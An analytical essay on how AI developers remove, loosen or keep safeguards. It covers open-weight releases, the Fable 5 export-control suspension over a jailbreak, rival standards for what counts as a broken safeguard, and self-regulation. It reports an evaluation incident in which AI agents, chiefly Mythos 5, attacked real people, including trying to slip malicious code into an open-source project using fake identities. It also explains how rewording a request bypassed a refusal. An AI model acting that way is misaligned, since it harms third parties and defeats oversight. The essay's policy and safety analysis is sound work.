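Meta had published the weights of its Llama models for years, but it kept Muse Spark closed when it launched the model in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a family of open-weight models that can run on a laptop, according to Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026). On 15 October it released the weights of a version of Muse Spark with 816 billion parameters, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*.

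Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) reports that the October release includes extra safety training for use outside Meta's own services. The training should help protect ordinary users, but it probably won't survive deliberate fine-tuning any better than other refusal training. Press reports of the launch do not mention a test like the one on gpt-oss, though Meta may have run one.

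Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said that the company also generally withholds its most advanced technology for reasons of security and performance, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Releasing only a less advanced model is less risky than releasing everything, but a company's second-best model can still be above a danger threshold.

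Open-weight models have improved a lot since gpt-oss. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a Chinese model from December 2025 that scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 on many reasoning tests. The paper argues that capability tests are not enough and that developers should also describe the likely attackers before they release weights. These descriptions would supply the estimates that Clymer and colleagues need of how many attackers there are and how patient they are, which the gpt-oss study mostly left out. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that without systematic testing before release, people may discover that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after someone misuses it.

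The inability argument will stop working as models improve. OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product, as High in biology in July 2025. If open-weight models trail hosted ones by four to eight months, some released in 2026 have probably reached a similar level. Their developers would need a different argument, perhaps that they had left the dangerous knowledge out of the training data, or that society could withstand the misuse.

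Clymer and colleagues show how their model could include the second of these. Better protection of critical infrastructure, for instance, would reduce an attacker's chance of success or the damage from a successful attack. In the worked example, halving every chance of success would reduce the uplift from an unprotected assistant from 15.5 to 7.75. That is a large improvement, but 7.75 is still more than the 4.25 that remained when evasion took a month.

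## When the developer removes the safeguard

An estimate of how long it takes to evade a safeguard holds only while the developer keeps that safeguard on. An outsider might need weeks to get past the chemistry assistant's weapons classifier, but the company that runs the assistant can turn the classifier off with a setting. The developer's motives affect how long the safeguards stay on, though not how well a given system resists attack.

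### What removal costs the developer

A developer that switches off or weakens its own safeguard may face four kinds of cost:

- The technical cost is the work of changing the system.
- The contractual cost is what the company owes to customers, insurers or partners if it promised them the safeguard.
- The reputational cost is the loss of trust among customers, staff and the public.
- The legal cost includes fines, lawsuits and restrictions on the business.

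A developer can usually remove its own safeguards with little technical work. Turning off a classifier takes almost none, and to get a model without refusals, the developer can fine-tune one or keep a copy from before refusal training. Restoring knowledge that was filtered out of the training data would take further training, but the developer, unlike an attacker, already knows which documents it left out.

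The other three costs mostly arise only if someone finds out. If p is the chance that outsiders discover the change, the expected cost is:

C_dev = C_tech + p × (C_contract + C_reputation + C_law)

Suppose loosening the weapons classifier would bring the chemistry company $2 million in extra sales, but discovery would cost it $5 million in broken contracts and lost trust. With a 20% chance of discovery, the expected cost is $1 million, and a company that cared only about money would loosen the classifier. With a 60% chance, the expected cost is $3 million and it would not. Real companies can't estimate the cost of lost trust this precisely, and a sincere company might keep the classifier as it is no matter how much it could earn by loosening it. Still, outsiders who want a safeguard to last can try to make discovery more likely or its consequences worse.

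### Lighter safeguards for selected users

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, the version for general use, has safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Claude Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards. Anthropic offered it to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing, a restricted programme that involves the US government.

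Defenders need to search their own systems for flaws, much as criminals search other people's. About 150 organisations had received an earlier preview of Mythos in April, and TechSpot reports that they had since found more than 10,000 critical flaws in their systems. The organisations reported this figure themselves, and it doesn't show how many flaws they would have found with a more restricted model.

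Fable's users get stricter treatment. Its safeguards can pass a sensitive request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model quickly. It said they would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes on harmless requests, and that it planned to reduce these mistakes. If Anthropic later loosened the safeguards, it might just be making the correction it had announced.

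Anthropic also plans a version for biomedical researchers that keeps the cyber safeguards and drops those for biology and chemistry, according to VKTR. OpenAI gives vetted security professionals a less restricted service.

In the uplift model of Clymer and colleagues, members of a programme like this spend no time evading safeguards, so the programme relies on vetting to keep attackers out. In the worked example, an unprotected chemistry assistant added 15.5 expected successes a year among 1,000 attackers. Two typical attackers who got through the vetting would add about 0.03, while half of the 1,000 using stolen accounts would add nearly 8. Testing such a programme therefore has to cover its identity checks and account security as well as the model.

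Stored records can help staff notice misuse that vetting misses. Anthropic keeps traffic from both versions for 30 days, even for customers whose earlier agreements promised to keep none, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Fable 5 as a Mythos Class AI Model* (2026).

### Switching safeguards off for tests

Testers switch off safeguards to learn what a model could do for someone who got past them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes this as standard for cyber evaluations. Without such tests, a developer deciding whether to release a model would have to guess how much uplift it could provide without safeguards.

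In July 2026 AISI asked AI agents, models that work through many steps on their own, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It had deliberately switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Nine of those runs involved Mythos 5 (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026).

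| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. It found no resulting harm, but judged that the agents had come close to succeeding in several cases.

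The table is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would behave this way elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. The runs were also not independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

The classifiers were off in all 122 runs and the great majority went as intended, so turning them off was not enough to cause the incident. Without any runs that had them on, the test cannot show how many of the 19 actions they would have blocked. AISI also blames the open internet access, a difficult task that was sometimes misconfigured, and the lack of monitoring designed for the test. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. OpenAI said the two sides had expected the tests to run differently, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

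How often the attack began also depended on the model. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the main run from one point onwards, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. In AISI's follow-up, Mythos 5 attacked just as often after AISI told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, according to The Indian Express's *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026).

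Classifiers that developers build to stop users' misuse may also block harmful actions that no user asked for. A tester who turns them off therefore needs another way to contain the model. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. It announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) that it had tightened its controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations. It then resumed most of its testing.

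AISI again disabled the safeguards when it tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026). This seems right, provided the new controls work, because testing with the classifiers on would leave the models' full capability unknown.

### Anthropic's change to its own policy

A developer can also weaken its promises about future safeguards while leaving its current safeguards in place. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In earlier versions, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains.

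Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that catastrophic risk depends on every leading developer. If one paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reports that a board member defended the more flexible policy as an alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

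Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. It currently counts a model as highly capable if the model could compress two years of AI progress into one.

1. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead of every competitor, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
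2. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Anthropic decides whether either situation applies, and it expects that it will often lack the information to be sure.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some of them conclude that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. Many now expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety but to do nothing that would interfere much with its business plans.

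Anthropic may be right that a pause might achieve little if less careful companies took the lead. Its critics may still be right about the promise, because people wanted it precisely for the time when keeping it would be hard, and Anthropic withdrew it because it expected such a time. The main disagreement is over whether a leading company that paused would persuade other companies or governments to act, or would only lose its influence. No company has tested this under the conditions Anthropic describes, which had not yet arisen, according to its policy.

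The rewrite left Claude as hard to jailbreak as before, but it made it easier for Anthropic to go ahead with a future model whose protections fell short. GovAI points out that Anthropic kept all its existing protections, and version 3.0 commits it to classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers.

### Telling justified removal from weakening under pressure

A commercial motive doesn't make removing a safeguard wrong. If the chemistry assistant refuses a toxicologist every week, fixing the classifier will both please a paying customer and correct a mistake. A removal is better judged by what the company knew before the change and what it did to limit the added risk.

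Suppose the company has logged hundreds of wrongful refusals a day. It trains a new classifier, and a red team finds that bypassing it still takes forty hours. The change looks like a correction. If the company instead raises the blocking threshold for everyone a week after a rival's launch, with no record of complaints and no new test, commercial pressure is the more likely explanation. Internal messages could show the company's reason, but outsiders rarely see them.

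The three cases differ in who gets the less protected system and what replaces the safeguard:

| | Mythos 5 | AISI's July tests | Anthropic's policy change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reason | Defenders need help that the safeguards block | Classifiers can hide a model's full capability | Competitors might not pause |
| Who gets the less protected system | Vetted organisations | Government testers | Possibly all users of a future model |
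| What replaces the safeguard or promise | Vetting and stored traffic | Isolation and monitoring, which proved too weak | Published goals and risk reports |

The case for Mythos 5 is fairly strong if the vetting works. AISI had a good reason to turn the classifiers off, but did too little to replace them. The policy change is harder to classify because Anthropic openly gives competition as its reason. Critics need to show that yielding to competitive pressure leaves the world less safe than resisting it would.

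### What makes removal more expensive

Outsiders can check a developer's conduct against its published commitments. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that describes its protections. It must keep to that description or disclose noteworthy changes, generally in a later report. If it weakened a safeguard the day after publishing a report, outsiders might not learn of the change for six months.

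Employees may find out sooner that a safeguard has been removed. Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with staff, lets them report breaches anonymously, and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. These measures make a secret removal riskier for whoever orders it.

Change logs make it harder for a developer to change a promise unnoticed. Anthropic publishes past versions of its policy, many of them with the changes marked. The log in version 3.4 lists four more versions between February and 8 July 2026. Outsiders may struggle to follow such frequent revisions, and a log gives them no power to stop one. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

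Outside testers can detect a change that the developer has not announced by repeating earlier requests with the same effort and comparing the results. Anyone with an ordinary account can do this for Fable 5, but testing Mythos 5 requires permission. AISI did not get access to the next version, Mythos 5.1, before its launch on 1 September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them.

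In October a British minister said that AISI was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The access depends on voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. A developer that wanted to hide a weaker safeguard could decline the test, though refusing might look suspicious.

Contracts can impose a financial penalty for breaking a promise. The chemistry company's insurer could require notice before anyone loosens the weapons classifier, and cancel the company's cover if it fails to give notice. To enforce this, the insurer would need to know which safeguards were on at a given date. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary on the summer's testing incidents, describes a suitable record, borrowed from software operations, that would show which version ran, how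 it was configured, who approved it and what changed.

Laws can put pressure on companies that would never sign such a contract. California's SB 53, for instance, makes safety protocols public, which helps outsiders notice a change. A law that set minimum protections would make some changes illegal. Anthropic deals with its legal duties in separate documents, so dropping a promise from its voluntary policy does not release it from those duties.

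### Safeguards that a developer could not remove

If the chemistry company could never switch off its weapons classifier, customers would not have to worry that new managers or a bad financial year would lead it to do so. But they would also have to live with the classifier's mistakes. Anthropic could reduce the wrongful refusals of its first prototype only because it controlled the system. A safeguard that nobody can change also can't be patched against a new jailbreak, a problem that developers of open-weight models already have with downloaded copies.

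A more practical aim is to make safeguards slow to loosen. A developer could, for example, be free to tighten a classifier at once but have to give 30 days' notice, run a new red-team test and get a second approval before loosening it. At the refusal rate of Anthropic's newest classifier system, a service with a million requests a day would refuse about 15,000 requests during the 30-day wait, nearly all of them harmless. That may be acceptable for weapons questions, but much less so for a hospital that needs help during a cyberattack. The rule would therefore need an emergency exception for vetted users, which attackers would try to exploit.

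Anthropic recommends a related control for AI systems that can automate or greatly speed up the work of leading research teams. Companies with such systems would probably need to limit the ability of all employees, including the chief executive, to bypass internal rules on their use. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it if other companies do not.

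Such a control would help against one person acting secretly, but the board could still agree to change the rules. To prevent that, someone outside the company would need a veto. But then a toxicologist whom the classifier wrongly blocked would have to wait for two organisations to agree on the correction.

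## The Fable 5 suspension and what counts as a broken safeguard

In June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5's release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model because officials had learned of a jailbreak. Anthropic accepted that the jailbreak worked but thought it too minor to justify the order. The two sides disagreed about how much has to get past a safeguard before it counts as broken.

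### The suspension and the return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, alongside Mythos 5, the version with lighter safeguards for selected organisations. Within two days, researchers at Amazon got Fable to give security help that it was supposed to refuse. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

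On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), calls this use of export controls unprecedented.

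Reuters and Bloomberg both saw Lutnick's letter. Reuters reported, in Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models. Bloomberg noted, in a report carried by News Times (2026), that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary, so he apparently named the danger without giving evidence for it.

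David Sacks, by then a White House adviser, gave a fuller account on X. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, that the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix it or withdraw Fable, and that Amodei had refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A source close to Anthropic said the company got 90 minutes to withdraw the model and no earlier warning of a security threat. Officials said they had spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate. Both accounts may be accurate, since Axios reported hours of talks before the 90-minute demand.

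The government also had reason to worry more about a gap in Fable's safeguards than in another model's, because Fable was a Mythos-class model and Anthropic had repeatedly said that such models had hacking skills too dangerous for general release. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, officials reasoned that if American researchers could get through the safeguards within days, foreign adversaries could too. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

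Mythos 5 came back first, on 26 June, for a list of approved organisations. In the letter allowing this, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

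By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block Amazon's technique. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, the department dropped the licence requirement because of such commitments. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the original decision had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026).

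### What the jailbreak produced

Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, gives the most detailed outside account of Amazon's report in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Anthropic had asked her to review the report, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. She writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable refused to review the code for security issues but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

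Moussouris considers this the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defenders. However, *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) points out that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for weaknesses.

Anthropic's description changed slightly over time. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentioned only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". On 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios for *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that such a "proof of concept" helps defenders understand what they need to protect, but can also give attackers a blueprint. He said only the Mythos models could turn these proofs of concept into fully autonomous attacks.

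Stamos organised an open letter against the controls, and nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June. They argued that other leading models had the same weakness. They also asked the government for transparent enforcement and enough time for companies to fix problems, according to Defense One (2026).

Several important claims in the dispute depend largely on the word of one side:

| Claim | Who makes it | What others have said |
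|---|---|---|
| Amodei refused to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable | Sacks | Unnamed officials agree; Anthropic's side says it had little time and no details |
| A Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak | Unnamed sources who spoke to Semafor | Semafor could not establish the evidence; Anthropic says the White House never raised it |
| Weaker models could do everything Fable did in Amazon's tests | Anthropic | The open letter agrees in general terms, but its signatories had mostly not read Amazon's report |
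| Thousands of hours of red-teaming produced no universal jailbreak | Anthropic | Timm and colleagues also found none among 1,500 combinations of public techniques |
| Government testers consider Fable's safeguards "extraordinarily strong" | Anthropic | The testers belong to the Commerce Department, which lifted the controls |

### If any bypass counts

Under the strictest standard, a safeguard is broken if someone gets past it even once. Fable's safeguards were broken by this standard, because Amazon got several answers that the classifiers should have stopped.

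Anthropic replies that it had set the classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and that Amazon's technique got some of these requests through but none of the dangerous ones. That is plausible for finding known flaws, but less convincing for the proof of concept. The exploit may have been trivial, but in July Anthropic listed exploit development among the high-risk activities it expected the classifiers to block.

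No leading model would meet this standard, since the AI Security Institute had jailbroken every system it had tested by December 2025. Anthropic wrote that the standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments". A government might accept halting deployment of a model far more dangerous than its rivals, because a small bypass can be an early sign of a larger one. But it would have to say how much more dangerous the model must be, or it could apply the standard to any company at any time.

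The most serious problem with this standard is that a developer could do better under it by blocking less. Suppose the company behind the chemistry assistant blocks every question that mentions chlorine, and a customer gets around the block to ask about cleaning a swimming pool. The customer has bypassed a safeguard. If the company had never blocked the question, the customer would have learned the same thing without bypassing anything. Similarly, Anthropic says that other public models found the same flaws that Fable did, without any jailbreak.

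Repairing every bypass can also hinder legitimate users. Anthropic reports that the new classifier stops Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine coding. In *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that defenders do this routine work all day, and that most of them will never qualify for Mythos. She also expects other American developers to make their safeguards oversensitive to avoid similar orders.

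### If only a universal bypass counts

Anthropic's position is closer to a second standard, under which a safeguard is broken only when one method unlocks many kinds of harmful help. To meet this standard, Amazon would have had to show the same technique working on many different tasks, such as writing malware and breaking into networks. As Moussouris and Anthropic describe it, Amazon's report did not show this, so by this standard Fable's safeguards were intact.

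Several competitors would have done worse by this standard. Timm and colleagues found universal jailbreaks for both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that someone else found one, and that it produced help with cyberattacks. A government that followed this standard would have left Fable alone and acted against some of its rivals, even though officials considered those rivals less capable.

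A narrow jailbreak can still do great damage, especially in cybersecurity. A novice building a biological weapon needs many correct answers, but someone trying to get into a hospital's network may need only one good exploit. A jailbreak that made Fable find unknown flaws in a single widely used program, and did nothing else, would be narrow, but few people would call the safeguard intact.

The second standard also depends on how hard people have looked for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic says the US government, the AI Security Institute and several private organisations took part in red-teaming Fable before launch, which makes the lack of one more impressive. But The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that participants in a public challenge found a universal jailbreak for an earlier Anthropic defence after five days and about 3,700 hours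 of combined effort. Anthropic thinks people will probably find universal jailbreaks eventually.

### If the bypass must add something new

Under a third standard, a safeguard is broken only if bypassing it gives people more help than they can already get from other tools. In this case, someone would have to show that an attacker using Fable with Amazon's technique could do more than the same attacker using, for example, GPT-5.5.

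After the suspension, Anthropic compared Fable with other models. It reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one proof of concept. If these results are right, Amazon's findings gave attackers nothing new.

They do not show what else the technique could have done. The researchers had used flaws that were already public or that they had planted themselves, so weaker models unsurprisingly found them too. A test on easy flaws cannot show whether Fable would have found difficult ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz proposed a better experiment in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. Testers would take real, unpatched code in which Mythos had found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. People who did not know where the flaw was would then try to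 exploit it, some using Fable with Amazon's technique and others using the weaker models. If the Fable group did no better, that would be good evidence that the technique provided no uplift.

Both sides relied on this standard to some extent. Anthropic compared what the jailbreak had produced with what other models could produce. The official who told Axios that other models did not meet the Mythos bar was comparing what the models could do without their safeguards. A government can use Anthropic's comparison to judge how much it has lost from this particular failure, and the official's to judge how much it could lose if a safeguard fails completely.

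Under this standard, a safeguard can count as broken only if the model has some ability that others lack. A model slightly behind the leaders could have no working safeguards and still pass, because its users could get the same help elsewhere. Two companies with equally dangerous models could each defend a weak safeguard by pointing to the other's. Wallace and colleagues warned that judging open-weight releases by marginal risk alone has the same problem.

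### A draft severity scale

In early July Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares it with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software. The draft runs from CJS-0, for findings of no concern, to CJS-4, for critical ones, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors add up scores for four things:

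- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- Breadth is how many different targets or tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill someone needs to turn it into an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The total sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise it, for example if no fix is likely soon, but cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop the assessment and rate the jailbreak CJS-0.

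The draft therefore combines the second and third standards, but a technique must meet the third to rate above zero. Based on Anthropic's test results, Amazon's technique would rate CJS-0, however simple it was to find and use. If an assessor decided that the proof of concept gave attackers even a slight advantage, the other three scores would also count, and a request this ordinary would probably score high for discoverability. The rating could depend heavily on whether the first score was zero or one, which is what the two sides disagreed about.

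A jailbreak's rating can change over time, as one of Anthropic's examples shows. Log4Shell was a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone else did would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would rate CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw. Rating jailbreaks this way makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but it is less useful for judging the safeguard, which would have failed in the same way both times.

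Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but object to developers grading jailbreaks of their own models, since a low grade protects a developer's reputation. They want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them and tell every affected company. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he might benefit from more demand for outside testing. Anthropic still calls the scale an early draft, and companies and governments have not yet agreed to use it as a standard.

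### Amazon's motives

Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sells access to its models through its cloud service, so it seems to have had little to gain from Fable's removal. But it also has many government customers and may have wanted to appear helpful to them. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, but Kahn found it unclear why Amazon had decided to test the safeguards. Jassy reportedly raised wider concerns about leading AI models and was not focused on Anthropic, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*.

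These motives matter because Amazon's researchers chose the code, the requests and the results to report. A tester could alarm officials by describing one proof of concept and leaving out a hundred refusals, or protect an investment by reporting the refusals and leaving out the proof of concept. Officials who heard only a summary by phone had good reason to ask what Amazon had left out and how often the technique had failed.

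But Amazon's motives don't affect how Fable responds when someone else sends it the same requests. Anthropic had a strong interest in showing that the technique did not work, but it reviewed the evidence and accepted that the technique did work. After that, nobody needed to trust Amazon on the basic result. People still disagreed about how much the result mattered, and settling that required comparisons with other models and harder code.

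The same applies to Moussouris. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, though she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). An unnamed source told Axios that the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat". Her politics and Anthropic's choice might affect her opinion of the export controls, but not whether Fable refused one request and answered the other. But while she was the only outside expert who had read the report, the public had to trust her description of it. Publishing the requests, the code and the number of attempts after Anthropic had fixed the weakness would have removed most of the need to trust her.

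Anthropic has changed Fable 5's classifiers and since released *Claude Fable 5.2*, so an outsider with an ordinary account can no longer try Amazon's technique on the system that prompted the order. Only Anthropic could provide that system, if it has kept both the June model and its classifiers.

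## How robustness tests are used in the debate on self-regulation

The Fable 5 dispute ended with a company making promises to a government, but AI developers usually set, test and enforce their own safety rules, which is called self-regulation. Both defenders and critics of self-regulation can cite robustness tests. Suppose experts need seven hours to jailbreak the chemistry assistant, up from ten minutes for the previous version. The company can point to the improvement as evidence that voluntary rules work, while a critic can reply that the experts still got a synthesis route within a working day. The jailbreak time alone is not enough to settle whether voluntary rules work.

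### Improvement under voluntary rules

One argument against new laws has three premises:

1. Safeguards have become much harder to bypass.
2. Developers achieved this under voluntary rules.
3. Safeguards will keep improving without a law.

The White House and six AI companies came close to this argument in the accord they announced on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Under the text quoted in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026), each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, but the signatories accept that lawmakers might later have reason to make these measures binding.

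AISI's comparison of two leading systems on biology shows that some safeguards have become much harder to bypass. But basic jailbreaks still worked on other companies' models, and even the seven hours the stronger system withstood may be too little. In the worked example of the chemistry assistant, safeguards that took six hours to evade prevented almost none of the uplift.

Developers made this progress mostly under voluntary rules, since both systems AISI compared came out before California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. However, a government institute was finding jailbreaks and reporting them to the companies, and some companies may have improved their safeguards partly to avoid regulation. The results therefore do not show what companies would have done without government involvement.

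The prediction that safeguards will keep improving is the hardest premise to defend. Companies can revise voluntary commitments, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. Progress at one company also may not spread to others. Grok 4.5, for example, was vulnerable to public techniques that other leading developers already defended against. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, states that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. It concludes that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability.

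Opponents of legislation have a better argument when they point out that safeguards change quickly. Anthropic had a far cheaper version of its Constitutional Classifiers within about a year of publishing the first. If a 2025 law had required the original design, companies might still be paying for it. This is a good reason for lawmakers not to require a particular method, but they could still require safeguards to achieve a particular result.

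### Broken models as proof of failure

Critics of self-regulation can point out that The Indian Express reports major safety gaps in every leading model AISI has tested. The argument that this proves self-regulation has failed goes as follows:

1. Testers have broken the safeguards of every leading model they tried.
2. Testers could not have broken adequate safeguards.
3. Companies would have built adequate safeguards if a law had required them.

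The first premise is well supported, but the second sets a standard that no known system meets. If skilled testers can break nearly every model, good or bad, another broken model reveals little about how well its developer did. Bayes' rule makes this precise. Let F be the hypothesis that self-regulation leaves developers with inadequate safeguards, and B the event that testers break a given model:

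odds of F after the test = odds of F before the test × P(B | F) / P(B | not F)

If testers break every model with inadequate safeguards and 95% of models with adequate ones, each broken model multiplies the odds of F by only about 1.05. If the tests were independent, breaking ten models in a row would raise the probability of F only from 50% to about 63%.

The cost of a bypass is more informative than its existence. If a cheap bypass, such as an old public jailbreak, works on 60% of models with inadequate safeguards but only 5% of those with adequate ones, a single success multiplies the odds that a model's safeguards are inadequate by 12. Critics would therefore do better to cite the $58 estimate for finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 than the fact that AISI eventually bypasses the safeguards of every model it tests.

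Nobody can yet test the claim that companies would have done better under a legal requirement. The European Union gained powers to enforce its rules on the most capable models only in August 2026, and the first audits under an Illinois law are due in 2028. Researchers would also have to separate the effect of the law from that of better technology.

Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister who created AISI, gave a different reason for government involvement. He told the New York Times that "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework." His objection would apply even if every safeguard were strong, because a company's assessment of its own safeguards may be correct, but others still cannot rely on it.

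### A law that sets the result

If robustness is measurable, a law could require a certain level of it and leave developers to choose how to reach it. This argument also has three premises:

1. Testers can measure robustness well enough for a legal decision.
2. A regulator can choose a level that keeps the risk acceptably low.
3. Developers know better than legislators how to reach that level.

AISI and GovAI have each called for agreed ways to judge whether safeguards are good enough. They recommend how developers and evaluators should work, but do not propose a legal minimum standard for safeguards.

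A rule for the chemistry assistant might say that qualified testers must spend 600 hours looking for a universal jailbreak for weapons requests, and that the assistant passes if they find none. If testers find such jailbreaks at a steady rate, once every m hours on average, then:

P(pass) = e^(−600/m)

| Average time to find a universal jailbreak | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 200 hours | 5% |
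| 600 hours | 37% |
| 2,000 hours | 74% |
| 12,000 hours | 95% |

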